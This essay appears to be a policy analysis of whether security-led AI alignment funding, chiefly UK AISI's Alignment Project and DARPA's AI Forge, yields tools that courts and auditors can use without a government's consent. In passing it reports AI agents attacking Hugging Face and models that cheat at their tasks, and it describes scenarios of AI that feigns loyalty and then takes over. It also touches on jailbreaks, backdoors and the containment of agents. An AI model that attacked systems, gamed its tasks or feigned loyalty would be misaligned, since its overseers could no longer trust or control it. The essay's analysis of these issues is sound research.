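| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical skill | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making changes | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
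| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The easiest ways for a state to change a model are also the shallowest. A ministry that rents a model could rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, but it would need a developer's help or a very large budget to remove a subject from the model's knowledge. A state can also affect models indirectly by controlling what people publish. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western models censor their answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text. China's regulator also intervenes directly by making developers test whether their chatbots refuse political questions.

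People can often use jailbreaks to get around post-training and run-time controls, which makes these controls unreliable for censorship. Ball and Hackemann describe, but don't adopt, a libertarian view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. Grants for adversarial robustness fund research on stopping jailbreaks. Such research makes it harder to get bomb instructions from a chatbot, but it would also make it harder to get forbidden history if the government had put that on the list of things to refuse.

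Even so, Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They point to reported suicides involving poorly aligned chatbots and to the help that criminals and terrorists could get from models without safeguards, and they expect the stakes to rise as AI acts more independently. They want independent auditors to see how developers align their models, and more competition so that people can switch models. They also propose standard tests for political bias and missing information that work without the developer's cooperation, so an overseer could use them without the controller's consent.

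People who make this case would also like researchers to be franker about misuse. Some leading conferences require each paper to include a statement on its ethical effects, but one analysis of statements from a 2020 conference found that most were superficial and dwelt on the benefits. ICML's guidelines let many authors meet this requirement with a stock sentence. Funders will learn little from asking grant applicants about misuse if applicants answer the way they do in papers.

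### Who decides how safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, worry more about AI failing in military use than about AI obeying too well. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public: how many deaths and injuries are acceptable in return for a technology's benefits.

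Khlaaf and Myers West base this on the work of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power, and who helped found the formal study of technological risk. They take two terms from this field. Risk tolerance is how much risk a society will put up with, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act to reduce it. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be roughly the risk people already accept in daily life.

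Starr also observed that people count harm in different ways. On an individual scale, each further day of disability counts as worse than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On a societal scale, which adds up the days, the two are equal. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to the total harm to society, in order to preserve the regime, while democracies use a mixture of both scales. He also held that a technical expert's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, and that it is a sign of autocracy when experts also decide what risk is acceptable.

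According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI technologists now do both, and justify it with a supposed arms race against China and with dangers that the two researchers call speculative. They also accuse the technologists of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the respected terms of safety engineering while changing their meanings.

In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people and its surroundings, but in AI the word often refers to whether a model has the right aims or how widely its abilities spread. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It is supposed to show that the system meets a target somebody else has set, but Google DeepMind's framework for advanced models uses safety cases to help set the target. Red-teaming in computer security tests whether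 an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, while in AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

These changes matter because the older methods produce checkable claims. Engineers rate safety functions on a four-level scale. At the strictest level, a function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, no more than once in ten. A company's assurance that its model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe includes no such number for an inspector to test.

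Khlaaf and Myers West also object to using general tests of AI ability as evidence that a system is fit for war. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. They describe an Israeli military algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target, but took no account of phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. A test of this particular use could reveal a fault like that, but a model's score on a set of puzzles would not.

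Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the US defence department's Task Force Lima, whose job was to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use. It tested general capabilities, and a unit for rapid experimentation later replaced it. Company secrecy and military classification make it hard for outsiders to tell how well such systems work. Khlaaf and Myers West also expect weaker military standards to spread to policing, energy and border control, because civilian engineers often borrow from military standards. They say UK AISI takes a similar approach to testing, but mention it only in passing and do not examine its grants.

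They treat the idea that AI models might act on their own and cause harm as speculation, which is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But their point about who sets the threshold does not depend on AI being weak, and if anything it matters more when the systems are powerful.

Khlaaf and Myers West want the Pentagon to keep its established engineering standards and do not oppose military involvement as such, so a defence funder that applied those standards to AI would answer much of their criticism. It would do little to address Friederich's concern that a leader could abuse AI. Research that made military AI more dependable would reduce the failures that worry Khlaaf and Myers West, but it would also make the AI a better tool for such a leader.

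### What the critics have not shown

Supporters of security funding can reply that methods useful to a censor also prevent serious harm, which Ball and Hackemann accept. Censors can also act without alignment research, as China does when it keeps Western chatbots out of the country. This reply answers concerns about censorship better than concerns about manipulation, because people notice when a chatbot is unavailable but may never notice that its answers are slanted.

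In liberal democracies, constitutions and courts also limit what a government may do with a chatbot. Ball and Hackemann reply that these limits depend on a strong rule of law and on officials who can check models, including foreign ones. The American constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, but it might protect a company that chose to slant the model itself.

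The coup scenario, published in April 2025, is explicitly a forecast. It depends on AI far more advanced than the systems of the time, able to surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategic planning. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which published *Extreme power concentration*, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. But it advises most people to keep the risk in mind and not to work on it directly yet, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

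A forecast can still be a good reason to prepare. Forethought argues that safeguards must exist before AI can help much with a coup, and Friederich warns that people may be unable to change an AGI's character after they have built it. But preparing would require more alignment research. A rule that AI must refuse illegal orders is useless if developers cannot make models follow it, and researchers must invent ways to detect secret loyalties. Halting alignment research would not remove the danger either. Forethought points out that a leader could attempt a coup with AI that only appeared loyal, and might succeed for a while before the AI took over.

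The largest gap in the critics' case is that none of them compares researchers who took security money with similar researchers who did not. Their work therefore cannot show either that the grants cause the harm or that they are harmless. Friederich reasons from a definition, and Forethought from scenarios and the history of coups. Ball and Hackemann show that governments and companies misuse alignment methods, but two of the methods they discuss came from Anthropic and OpenAI, not from a security-funded programme. Khlaaf and Myers West mostly examine what companies and the Pentagon have written.

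### Four questions that divide the two cases

The opposing cases overlap. Barak wants outsiders to be able to question AI systems, and Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. Supporters and critics of security funding differ mainly in how they expect governments to behave.

Supporters of security funding expect its calls for proposals to cover problems that threaten everyone, such as AI that escapes its developers. Critics expect funders to ask for AI that carries out its operator's intentions, with little or nothing about detecting abuse by the operator. Funders publish many of these calls, so this is the easiest disagreement to settle.

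Inspection tools help courts as well as commanders only if the courts can get the tools and the findings. A judge or a journalist can challenge a ministry's account of its own system if the government publishes its tests. But if only the agencies that use AI receive the findings, Khlaaf and Myers West are right to worry that nobody independent can check the findings.

A security agency might pay researchers for work they were going to do anyway, in which case its motives would matter little. It might also draw them away from questions that courts and auditors need answered. Telling which has happened requires knowing what the same researchers studied before they were funded, or what similar researchers studied without the funding.

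Whether an AI follows its operator or the law when the two conflict depends on what governments demand from the AI they buy and regulate, so even a fair and open research programme cannot guarantee a good outcome. Research on reliable obedience protects benefits claimants from unlawful orders if the ministry's AI puts the law above the minister. If the AI puts the minister first, the same research lets the ministry carry out an unlawful order without asking anyone like Colonel Kim for permission.

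## What the British-led alignment fund asks researchers to do

UK AISI published its call for the Alignment Project in July 2025, five months after a minister rewrote the institute's mandate to put security first. The call also gave security priority.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess the risks of advanced AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It would no longer cover bias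 or freedom of speech.

The institute also edited its website. Politico, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, noticed that the reasons for testing models no longer included "public accountability" and instead included keeping the public "safe and secure". The institute changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" and removed mentions of unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. "Public accountability" may have referred to AI companies more than to ministries, and new wording on a website is weak evidence of what scientists work on. But after February 2025, the institute no longer listed accountability as one of its purposes.

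In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) insisted that the institute's work would not change and said the new name better matched priorities the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with what Rishi Sunak said when he set up the institute in 2023. He said it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, as reported in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

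Kyle's better argument was that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. Writing to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and to the department's work on AI assurance. But the challenge pays for solutions to bias and does not make anyone responsible for finding out whether a particular ministry's system is biased.

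Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. A state's own systems can easily be biased, like those of the benefits ministry that treats one district's claimants with extra suspicion. By dropping bias from the mandate, Kyle removed one of the few subjects that could have led UK AISI to examine the government's own use of AI.

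Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, had a different worry about the defence partnership, which was that superficial checks could let unready systems pass as safe. She welcomed signs that UK AISI might investigate the risks of using advanced AI in defence, but wanted the evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

UK AISI was still interested in AI that escapes human control after the change, although some observers, including Fortune (2025), took it to have lost interest in that too. Kyle's letter to Onwurah warned of risks from "the models themselves", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it still took the problem of controlling very advanced systems seriously. Transformer described the renaming as mainly an attempt to please President Trump, but also a sensible return to catastrophic risks, because Republicans had been rejecting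 whole safety packages over the parts about bias. The Alignment Project supports that reading, since it is about AI that its makers cannot control.

### Who put up the money

The fund opened with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. The public funders are UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and ARIA in Britain, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR in Canada, and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The corporate funders are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The rest are charities and private investment funds: Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

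No defence ministry or intelligence agency is on the list. If military priorities affect the fund, they do so through UK AISI's mandate and partnerships, which give the military less influence than a seat on the selection board would.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. The company said its money would not influence how the fund chooses projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant. But the fund's rules let any funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria, and Zico Kolter, one of the fund's seven expert advisers, also sits on OpenAI's board. None of this shows that OpenAI steered a grant, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

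Ministers have given two reasons for spending public money this way. At the launch, Kyle tied alignment to national security. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, he said alignment makes AI systems behave "as we want them to" and so always act in "our best interests". But when a ministry uses AI to handle claims, what the ministry wants can differ from what is best for the claimants. By February 2026 the emphasis had moved to the economy. The UK government reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to the use of AI and said alignment research tackles it.

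A government that wants people to adopt AI has some reason to fund tools that let them check it, because checking is one way to build trust. It can also seek trust by announcing that experts have made AI safe, which costs less and gives nobody outside the government any new power.

### Two questions about collective security

UK AISI built the call around two questions. The first is how to stop AI systems from "carrying out actions that pose risks to our collective security", even when the systems attempt them. The second is how to design systems that "do not attempt to carry out such actions in the first place". In a post on the online forum LessWrong, the Alignment Project calls the first question "AI Control" and the second "AI Alignment".

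"Collective security" could include protection from one's own government, but the fund's statement of scope limits it to ways of reducing safety and security risks from *misaligned* AI systems. If a minister ordered the benefits ministry's AI to turn down claimants unlawfully and it complied, the system would be doing what its controller wanted. It would therefore not be misaligned under the usual definition of intent alignment, and research on detecting such an order would be out of scope. An applicant could argue that the system is misaligned with society, but it is unclear from the call whether UK AISI would have agreed.

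To win a grant, an application had to meet all five of the fund's criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. None of them concerns who gains power from the result. An applicant could win a grant without considering whether a police force might misuse the method, and a method that only a court could use would earn no extra credit for that. Actionability comes closest, because under it UK AISI asked applicants to consider the needs of industry and regulators. Regulators can be overseers, so the criteria take some account of oversight, but they do not favour regulators over the companies they regulate.

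The call was more open than its security language suggests. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that non-technical proposals, including ones on governance and policy, were welcome if they fitted the priorities and met the criteria. A legal scholar could therefore have proposed a study of how courts should examine AI evidence. Projects on data privacy could qualify if they had a link to AI safety and security. Both general methods and methods specific to sectors such as defence or health were acceptable, so a proposal aimed at the armed forces had no built-in advantage.

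At a webinar in August 2025, an applicant asked how the fund would make its results practical for regulators and developers and accessible to the public. The published answer refers to the actionability criterion but states that "no specific operational measures to ensure accessibility were given". The organisers had evidently thought more about whether people in the field would use the research than about making it accessible to others.

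The list of research topics reflects the interests of UK AISI's scientists as well as its ministers. According to the LessWrong post, the organisers deliberately chose areas they think other AI safety researchers underrate, and described some topics in more detail because staff or their collaborators already worked on them. Many of the alignment questions, for example, are about scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI that is better than they are at the task. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, had helped invent it. A minister focused on national security would be unlikely to propose that topic, and its prominence probably owes more to who UK AISI hired than to its mandate.

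### The first cut

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in eight applicants (101) reached the second stage, and most of those won a grant. The 60 winning projects are spread across eight countries.

Different people ran the fund's two review stages. In the first, UK AISI's research sponsors, experts attached to the fund, reviewed the quality of short proposals. Sponsors then spent several weeks helping the shortlisted teams improve their plans. In the second, a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the revised plans before a selection board made the final decisions. Keeping the sponsors off that panel was a sensible precaution against their favouring teams they had coached. But the panel saw only proposals the sponsors had shortlisted, and the published timetable allowed one week between the application deadline and the first results.

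UK AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. A team that had proposed a tool for auditors would not know whether it was rejected because the idea was weak or because the funders did not consider it alignment research. Only the funders could compare the roughly 700 failed proposals with the successful ones to check for bias.

### What an overseer could do with the results

The consent test can still be applied to the funded projects by asking whether an overseer could use the finished result without the controller's permission. UK AISI's announcement describes three of the projects, and the Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) describes two more by its researchers Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. The answers below interpret those short descriptions, and UK AISI has not classified its grants this way.

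| Project | What the researchers are developing | Usable without consent? |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI that shows its sources and reasoning | Depends on access |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for AI in use | Partly |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | A training method with more predictable results | No |
| Kong | A way to correct a model's bad habits through further training | No |
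| Jiang | Estimates of rare failures that ordinary tests miss | Depends on access |

Of the five projects, two clearly fail, two could pass or fail depending on access, and one partly passes. Five projects out of 60 are too few to describe the whole fund, and UK AISI picked three of them as showcases. A charity's grants might also give similar results, because most technical alignment research is for people who build models.

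Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser is designed to follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. Kong will test a statistical method for correcting a model that has learned to cheat at its task or drifted from its purpose. Only someone who trains the model can use either method, though the people affected by the model may well benefit.

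Jiang's work could be more useful to an auditor. Jiang plans to measure rare failures with statistical tools borrowed from fields that study rare events. If the benefits system makes a disastrous error in one claim out of every 10,000, an auditor who tests 1,000 typical claims has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no such error, and might wrongly declare the system safe. An auditor could use these tools on a public chatbot without asking anyone, but would need access to run them on the benefits system.

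### LawZero and the economists

LawZero is building an AI, while Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are studying the rules around AI systems.

LawZero's Scientist AI records where its information came from, and LawZero trains the component that checks its hypotheses to have as little agency as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone. If the ministry ran its benefits system on Scientist AI, a court would still need the ministry's logs to learn why a claim was refused. But if LawZero made a copy available, the court could run it on the claimant's file to check whether the medical evidence supported a refusal. The ministry could not prevent this, because claimants can hand over their own medical evidence. The court would then have a second opinion on the decision, but it still would not know what instructions the ministry had given its own system.

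Bergemann and Morris use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to produce a desired outcome, and information design, which studies who should learn what. Their project is more relevant than LawZero's to the question of who checks whom. Economists could use these tools to calculate how often an auditor should inspect a ministry that would rather hide its mistakes, or what the ministry should have to disclose before an inspection. Parliament could then write these requirements into law without the ministry's agreement.

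However, mechanism design starts from somebody's objective. If Parliament sets it, the economists may find rules that expose a ministry's errors, but if the ministry does, the same mathematics could show it how to disclose just enough to satisfy an auditor. The second half of the project examines what AI systems should remember and what they should deliberately forget, since designers can erase a machine's memory but not a person's. Forgetting could protect claimants' privacy, or stop a system from using what it learned in one case against somebody in another, but it could also destroy the record that a judge needs.

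UK AISI expects the economists' work to help "policymakers and AI developers". Requiring the economists to also work through one case with an auditor or a court as the designer would have added little work and made the project considerably more useful to overseers.

### Systemic Safety and Safeguarded AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first grant scheme at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The Systemic Safety grants paid for research to help society cope with AI in places such as hospitals and financial markets. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the scheme funded 20 projects out of more than 300 applications, with up to £200,000 for each.

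Judging only by titles and UK AISI's brief summaries, eight of the 20 deal with public bodies' use of AI, with accountability, or with protecting workers or privacy:

- Two are about the state's own use of AI, one in the public sector generally and one in judicial decisions.
- Another two concern accountability and the investigation of AI incidents.
- Four concern workers' skills and safety, or privacy risks from wearable devices and from AI that can locate people from photographs.

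The other 12 cover subjects such as telecoms networks, investment, disinformation and the behaviour of AI agents in games. Titles give limited information, so someone else might group two or three projects differently. Still, several of these grants could clearly help people outside the controller's chain of command, which is harder to say of the alignment projects described above.

That scheme also chose projects differently from the Alignment Project, whose sponsors made both the first and the final selection. Two parts of UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, led the evaluation. More than 150 outside reviewers drew up a shortlist of 82 proposals, an expert panel assessed them, and UK AISI staff chose the winners.

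The Systemic Safety scheme and the Alignment Project would probably have funded different work even without the renaming, because the first was about society's resilience and the second about the behaviour of AI systems. UK AISI did design the first before Kyle changed the mandate and the second afterwards, and in between it opened the Challenge Fund, which concentrates on four "AI security challenges". But it announced the 20 Systemic Safety winners after the renaming, so the new mandate did not stop it from funding work on courts and unions. The balance of money is more worrying, since those 20 grants can have cost at most £4 million, against £27 million for alignment, and the Systemic Safety scheme is now closed.

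ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and "sociotechnical integration", or fitting the technology into society. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Overseers have reason to like it because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and an auditor with the right software can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

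The auditor would still need the proof, the specification and some assurance that both belong to the system in use. A proof shows only that the system meets its specification, even if the specification is unfair. If the ministry's specification said that claims from one district need twice as much evidence, a correct proof would show that the system always applies this rule. But the rule would be in writing, and a court that obtained the specification could find it. That would be an improvement on a system whose prejudice is spread across billions of weights. Much therefore depends on who writes the specifications and who may read them, and ARIA's sociotechnical teams may matter as much to citizens as its mathematicians.

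### The round that did not happen

When UK AISI announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. But by August it had posted a notice on the fund's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expected to offer other academic grants but did not name a replacement, and the notice gave no reason for the change. In September ARIA still listed funding under Safeguarded AI as open.

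Irving now helps to run Resolution, a new AI safety organisation that had raised $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) by August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire fund. Resolution plans to combine automated alignment research with theory, and it had nearly 30 staff within a couple of months.

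However, Resolution was advertising for staff, and a university team that wants to build tools for auditors needs a grant, so Resolution is no substitute for a public call. The Alignment Project would have accepted a proposal for such tools, even if nothing in its criteria favoured one.

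## What the American defence-led programme asks researchers to do

AI Forge began as one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The sentence called for a technology programme led by DARPA, working with NSF and the Commerce Department's testing centre, to advance interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The White House put a defence agency in charge of this programme from the start, whereas no defence ministry pays into the British fund.

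The government had an alternative to a defence-led programme. Before the plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* urged the White House science office and NSF to make these subjects research priorities, and suggested DARPA as one of the agencies that could contribute.

### From one sentence to fifteen challenges

DARPA used the January 2026 workshop and conversations with the people who wrote the action plan to turn the sentence into research questions, and published fifteen of them in June. It does not name the eight AI companies that took part or the "other government stakeholders" it mentions. *Frontier AI for National Security*, a set of slides by the programme's manager (Marge, 2026), lists the participants as the companies, the chief AI officers of the military and intelligence agencies, NSF and NIST.

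Nobody on that list checks the executive branch from outside, as a court, congressional committee, auditor, news organisation or civil liberties group would. The list also has no universities, although only universities can apply for the money. The absence of universities suggests that DARPA was asking future users what they needed, which is ordinary practice in defence research, rather than deliberately excluding critics. But the effect on the questions is much the same, because civil liberties lawyers, for example, had no chance to propose any.

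DARPA argues that the programme is needed because companies build AI for speed and usefulness, while the armed forces need AI that works in life-or-death situations, acts faster than people can supervise and meets strict certification standards. Meeting those needs brings little immediate profit, and Marge's slides state that the market will not meet them. Barak also expects companies to do too little safety work, but he is thinking of harm to society, while DARPA's concern is AI that is not ready for missions.

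DARPA writes that the programme "helps steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security needs, and that it hopes to make these directions attractive investments for AI companies. According to DARPA's launch statement, the programme also rests on the hypothesis that such research can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. If it is right, courts and auditors will sooner have more government AI systems to check.

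### Whose intent the AI must follow

DARPA's definition of AI control refers to "human intent" but doesn't specify whose. It could be that of the legislators who wrote a rule or the officer who applies it. In DARPA's criteria for success, the human is usually the operator, and the phrase "operator intent" appears four times in the control challenges. DARPA wants evidence that a steerable model adheres to operator intent. It treats an AI agent as untrustworthy if its learned goals diverge from operator intent, and wants automatic correction when the agent's behaviour does.

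The other measure of success is mission performance. Researchers must contain agents without making missions less effective, and correct them without disrupting fast-paced operations. A group of agents under attack should still achieve its main objectives. Soldiers who depend on a system can reasonably demand all of this. But none of the fifteen challenges covers what a system should do if its operator gives an unlawful order, or the kind of limits on use that the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing that year.

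DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. Whether this guards against bad orders depends on whom the model asks. Suppose such a model had been clearing helicopter flights over Seoul on the night of martial law. It might well have noticed that the callers had not stated the flights' purpose and asked its operator about it. If the operator was the martial law command, the helicopters would have been on their way within seconds. The same technical ability would have held the helicopters back if the model's rules had required it to ask a judge or the speaker of the assembly instead.

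DARPA could fairly answer that military law already covers unlawful orders and that its programme is about AI that malfunctions. But military law relies on people like Colonel Kim, who can refuse them, and the programme is meant for systems that act faster than people can supervise.

### The consent test, fifteen times

The table below gives the aim of each challenge and the answer to the consent test. The answers are judgements based on DARPA's stated aims, and a particular project could turn out better or worse for overseers than its challenge suggests.

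| Area | What researchers should make possible | Usable without consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Finding which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions | Depends on access |
| Interpretability | Tracing failures that emerge over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Depends on access |
| Interpretability | Producing explanations automatically for different users, and verifying them | Depends on access |
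| Interpretability | Showing why an AI agent took a particular series of actions | Depends on access |
| Interpretability | Judging AI-made science that surpasses human expertise | Yes |
| Control | Models that stay steerable and know when to ask for help | No |
| Control | A full record of where a system's parts came from | Depends on access |
| Control | Secure containment of agents | No |
| Control | Correction of agents while they are running | No |
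| Control | Tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use | Depends on access |
| Robustness | Models that withstand corrupted training data | No |
| Robustness | Defences against attackers who learn and adapt | No |
| Robustness | Groups of agents that keep working when some are compromised | No |
| Robustness | Safe learning from new data during use | No |
| Robustness | Standard, credible measures of robustness | Depends on access |

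Of the 15 challenges, one passes, seven pass or fail depending on access, and seven fail. The eight that could help an overseer at least some of the time include all five on interpretability, two of the five on control and one of the five on robustness.

The research that clearly passes, on how to judge AI-made science, has little to do with how the state treats people. Once researchers have good methods, a journal or a rival laboratory can apply them to any published discovery without asking whoever ran the AI. That is useful, but it would not help a claimant whose benefits the ministry has refused.

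Some of the other answers are debatable. Work on corrupted training data may include tests that reveal a backdoor (a secret trigger for bad behaviour) from how a model acts. An auditor could use such a test, and reclassifying that challenge would change the count to eight that depend on access and six that fail. A more generous reader might pass the benchmarks outright because anyone could run them on a public chatbot.

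On this measure, the defence call does not look clearly worse than the British fund, whose five projects with published descriptions had a similar mix of results. Both samples are small, and the five projects are not directly comparable with the fifteen challenges. Still, the similarity suggests that the result depends more on what alignment researchers study than on whether their funder is military or civilian.

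However, access will often be harder to get in AI Forge's setting. An expert examining an intelligence agency's system may need a security clearance from the executive branch as well as a court order. Anything that depends on access is therefore less useful against a spy agency than against a benefits ministry, even if both use the same tool.

### What DARPA means by accountability

One of the challenges has "verifiable accountability" in its title. DARPA wants researchers to find the root causes of failures so that *operators* can analyse errors, "assign accountability" and prevent a repeat. It also describes auditing as something operators do with a precise view of their own systems. The other users it mentions include decision-makers and the officials who certify systems for use. It does not mention courts, Congress, inspectors general or the press.

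An airline's engineers do comparable work after a fault, and this makes passengers safer. But such work differs from accountability to citizens, because the people assigning blame are employed by an organisation that may deserve some of it. Suppose the benefits ministry traced a wave of wrong refusals to a supplier's software update. It could correctly blame the supplier without mentioning that the minister had ignored three warnings about the update.

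The records DARPA wants would nevertheless be valuable to an overseer. In the same challenge, DARPA asks for tools that continuously monitor a system and keep verifiable records of its interactions. The tools must work without access to the model's internals, which most outside experts also lack. A court that obtained those records could see what the ministry's staff had told the system to do.

The challenge on provenance goes further and asks for an end-to-end record of how a system came to be, from its training to its use. DARPA wants the record to show, among other things, exactly what is running, which parts a person wrote and which an AI wrote, and what has changed since the last version. The court in the benefits case has to know which version ran on the day, and at present a ministry might truthfully reply that it can't tell. DARPA suggests cryptographic signatures, which would make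 later tampering with the record detectable, and tests that compare how two versions behave. Such a test could show that an update in March had made the system harsher towards one district. I expect this defence-funded research to do more for claimants than many projects with friendlier aims, provided a law makes ministries keep the records and hand them over.

DARPA also warns that automated explanations can be fluent but false, and asks for continuous verification so that they do not deceive people. A judge needs that protection at least as much as a commander does. If the ministry's system refused a claim because of a postcode but wrote a persuasive letter giving a different explanation, neither the claimant nor the judge would have any obvious reason to doubt the letter.

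Privacy gets much less attention. The report's introduction lists protecting the privacy of individuals and organisations among the needs of national security, but none of the fifteen challenges has this as its main aim. The closest is the containment challenge, which calls for limits that stop an agent from leaking or mixing data when it works across several datasets or classification levels. Such limits could keep somebody's medical file out of a tax investigation. But DARPA is concerned with agents that leak or mix data inadvertently. If an agency told its agent to combine the two files, the agent would be following operator intent, and containment would protect the citizen only if it also restricted the operator.

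### Who may apply and who chooses

In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked American universities to describe their AI research, their links with defence contractors and whether they could handle classified work. DARPA planned projects of up to a year, with awards from $750,000 to $3 million or more. It received nearly 130 responses, so interest extended beyond a few universities with a long history of military research. Howard University, Yale and the military academy at West Point are all on the forum's list.

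Only American universities and military academies can apply, which excludes national laboratories and government-funded research centres. According to GovSignals, each university may submit one proposal per cycle, which must address one challenge and include a signed endorsement from the university's administration. Every foreign participant, even a permanent resident, needs a separate justification and must be approved before the team can pitch.

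Under the one-proposal rule, universities choose between projects before they apply, and the government doesn't see those choices. If one computer scientist wants to build tools for auditors and a colleague wants to defend drones against hackers, their university has to pick one, and administrators who want to win will probably submit the project closest to DARPA's wording. If that excludes the auditing project, it won't appear in a count of rejected applications.

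After that, the Governing Council chooses teams to pitch and then selects the winners. In Marge's slides, DARPA leads the council, with NSF as co-lead. The AI companies form a scientific advisory board, and a separate board advises on national security. The slides show no board for the public, the courts or Congress. The winning teams have twelve months before they demonstrate their results to the council.

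Riverside Research, which administers the forum, describes itself as a "national security nonprofit" that serves the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies (Riverside Research, 2026). It issues the call for proposals, passes submissions to the council and negotiates the contracts. Since the council picks the winners, Riverside's background probably affects the research less than the council's does.

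The licensing policy is better for outsiders than the governance. GovSignals encourages teams to use Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify software, and accepts equivalents if the government approves. It also requires the work to qualify as fundamental research, a category in American policy for work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. In its June request, though, DARPA required teams to share their work with other members of the forum but only preferred open-source licensing. If a team obtained an exception, the companies and agencies could have its tool, but a court's expert could not.

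AI Forge's funding is comparable with Britain's. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* put it at $40 million, which would pay for 26 projects at the first cycle's maximum of $1.5 million each, before any spending on computing or administration. In October 2026 the Pentagon and NSF also announced an agreement to coordinate research. One purpose of the agreement is to speed the transition of promising technologies, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*.

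None of this money had produced public results by late August 2026, when GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Its *AI Forge Research Forum* describes the first cycle as closed. For now, readers can judge AI Forge only by its questions and rules.

### Fewer questions in the second cycle

DARPA promised to revisit the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas for the second set and gives 23 October as the date for the next schedule. The new area, AI assurance, covers verifying difficult AI results and justifying continued trust in a system.

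The question for the control area is now whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as mission objectives change and automated AI capabilities grow. "Authority" is a more legal word than "intent", since a person can intend something without having the right to order it. The word might have led to questions about who is entitled to command a system, but the question is only whether authority is "effective", not whether it is lawful. An officer who ordered an illegal raid would have effective authority over any system that carried it out.

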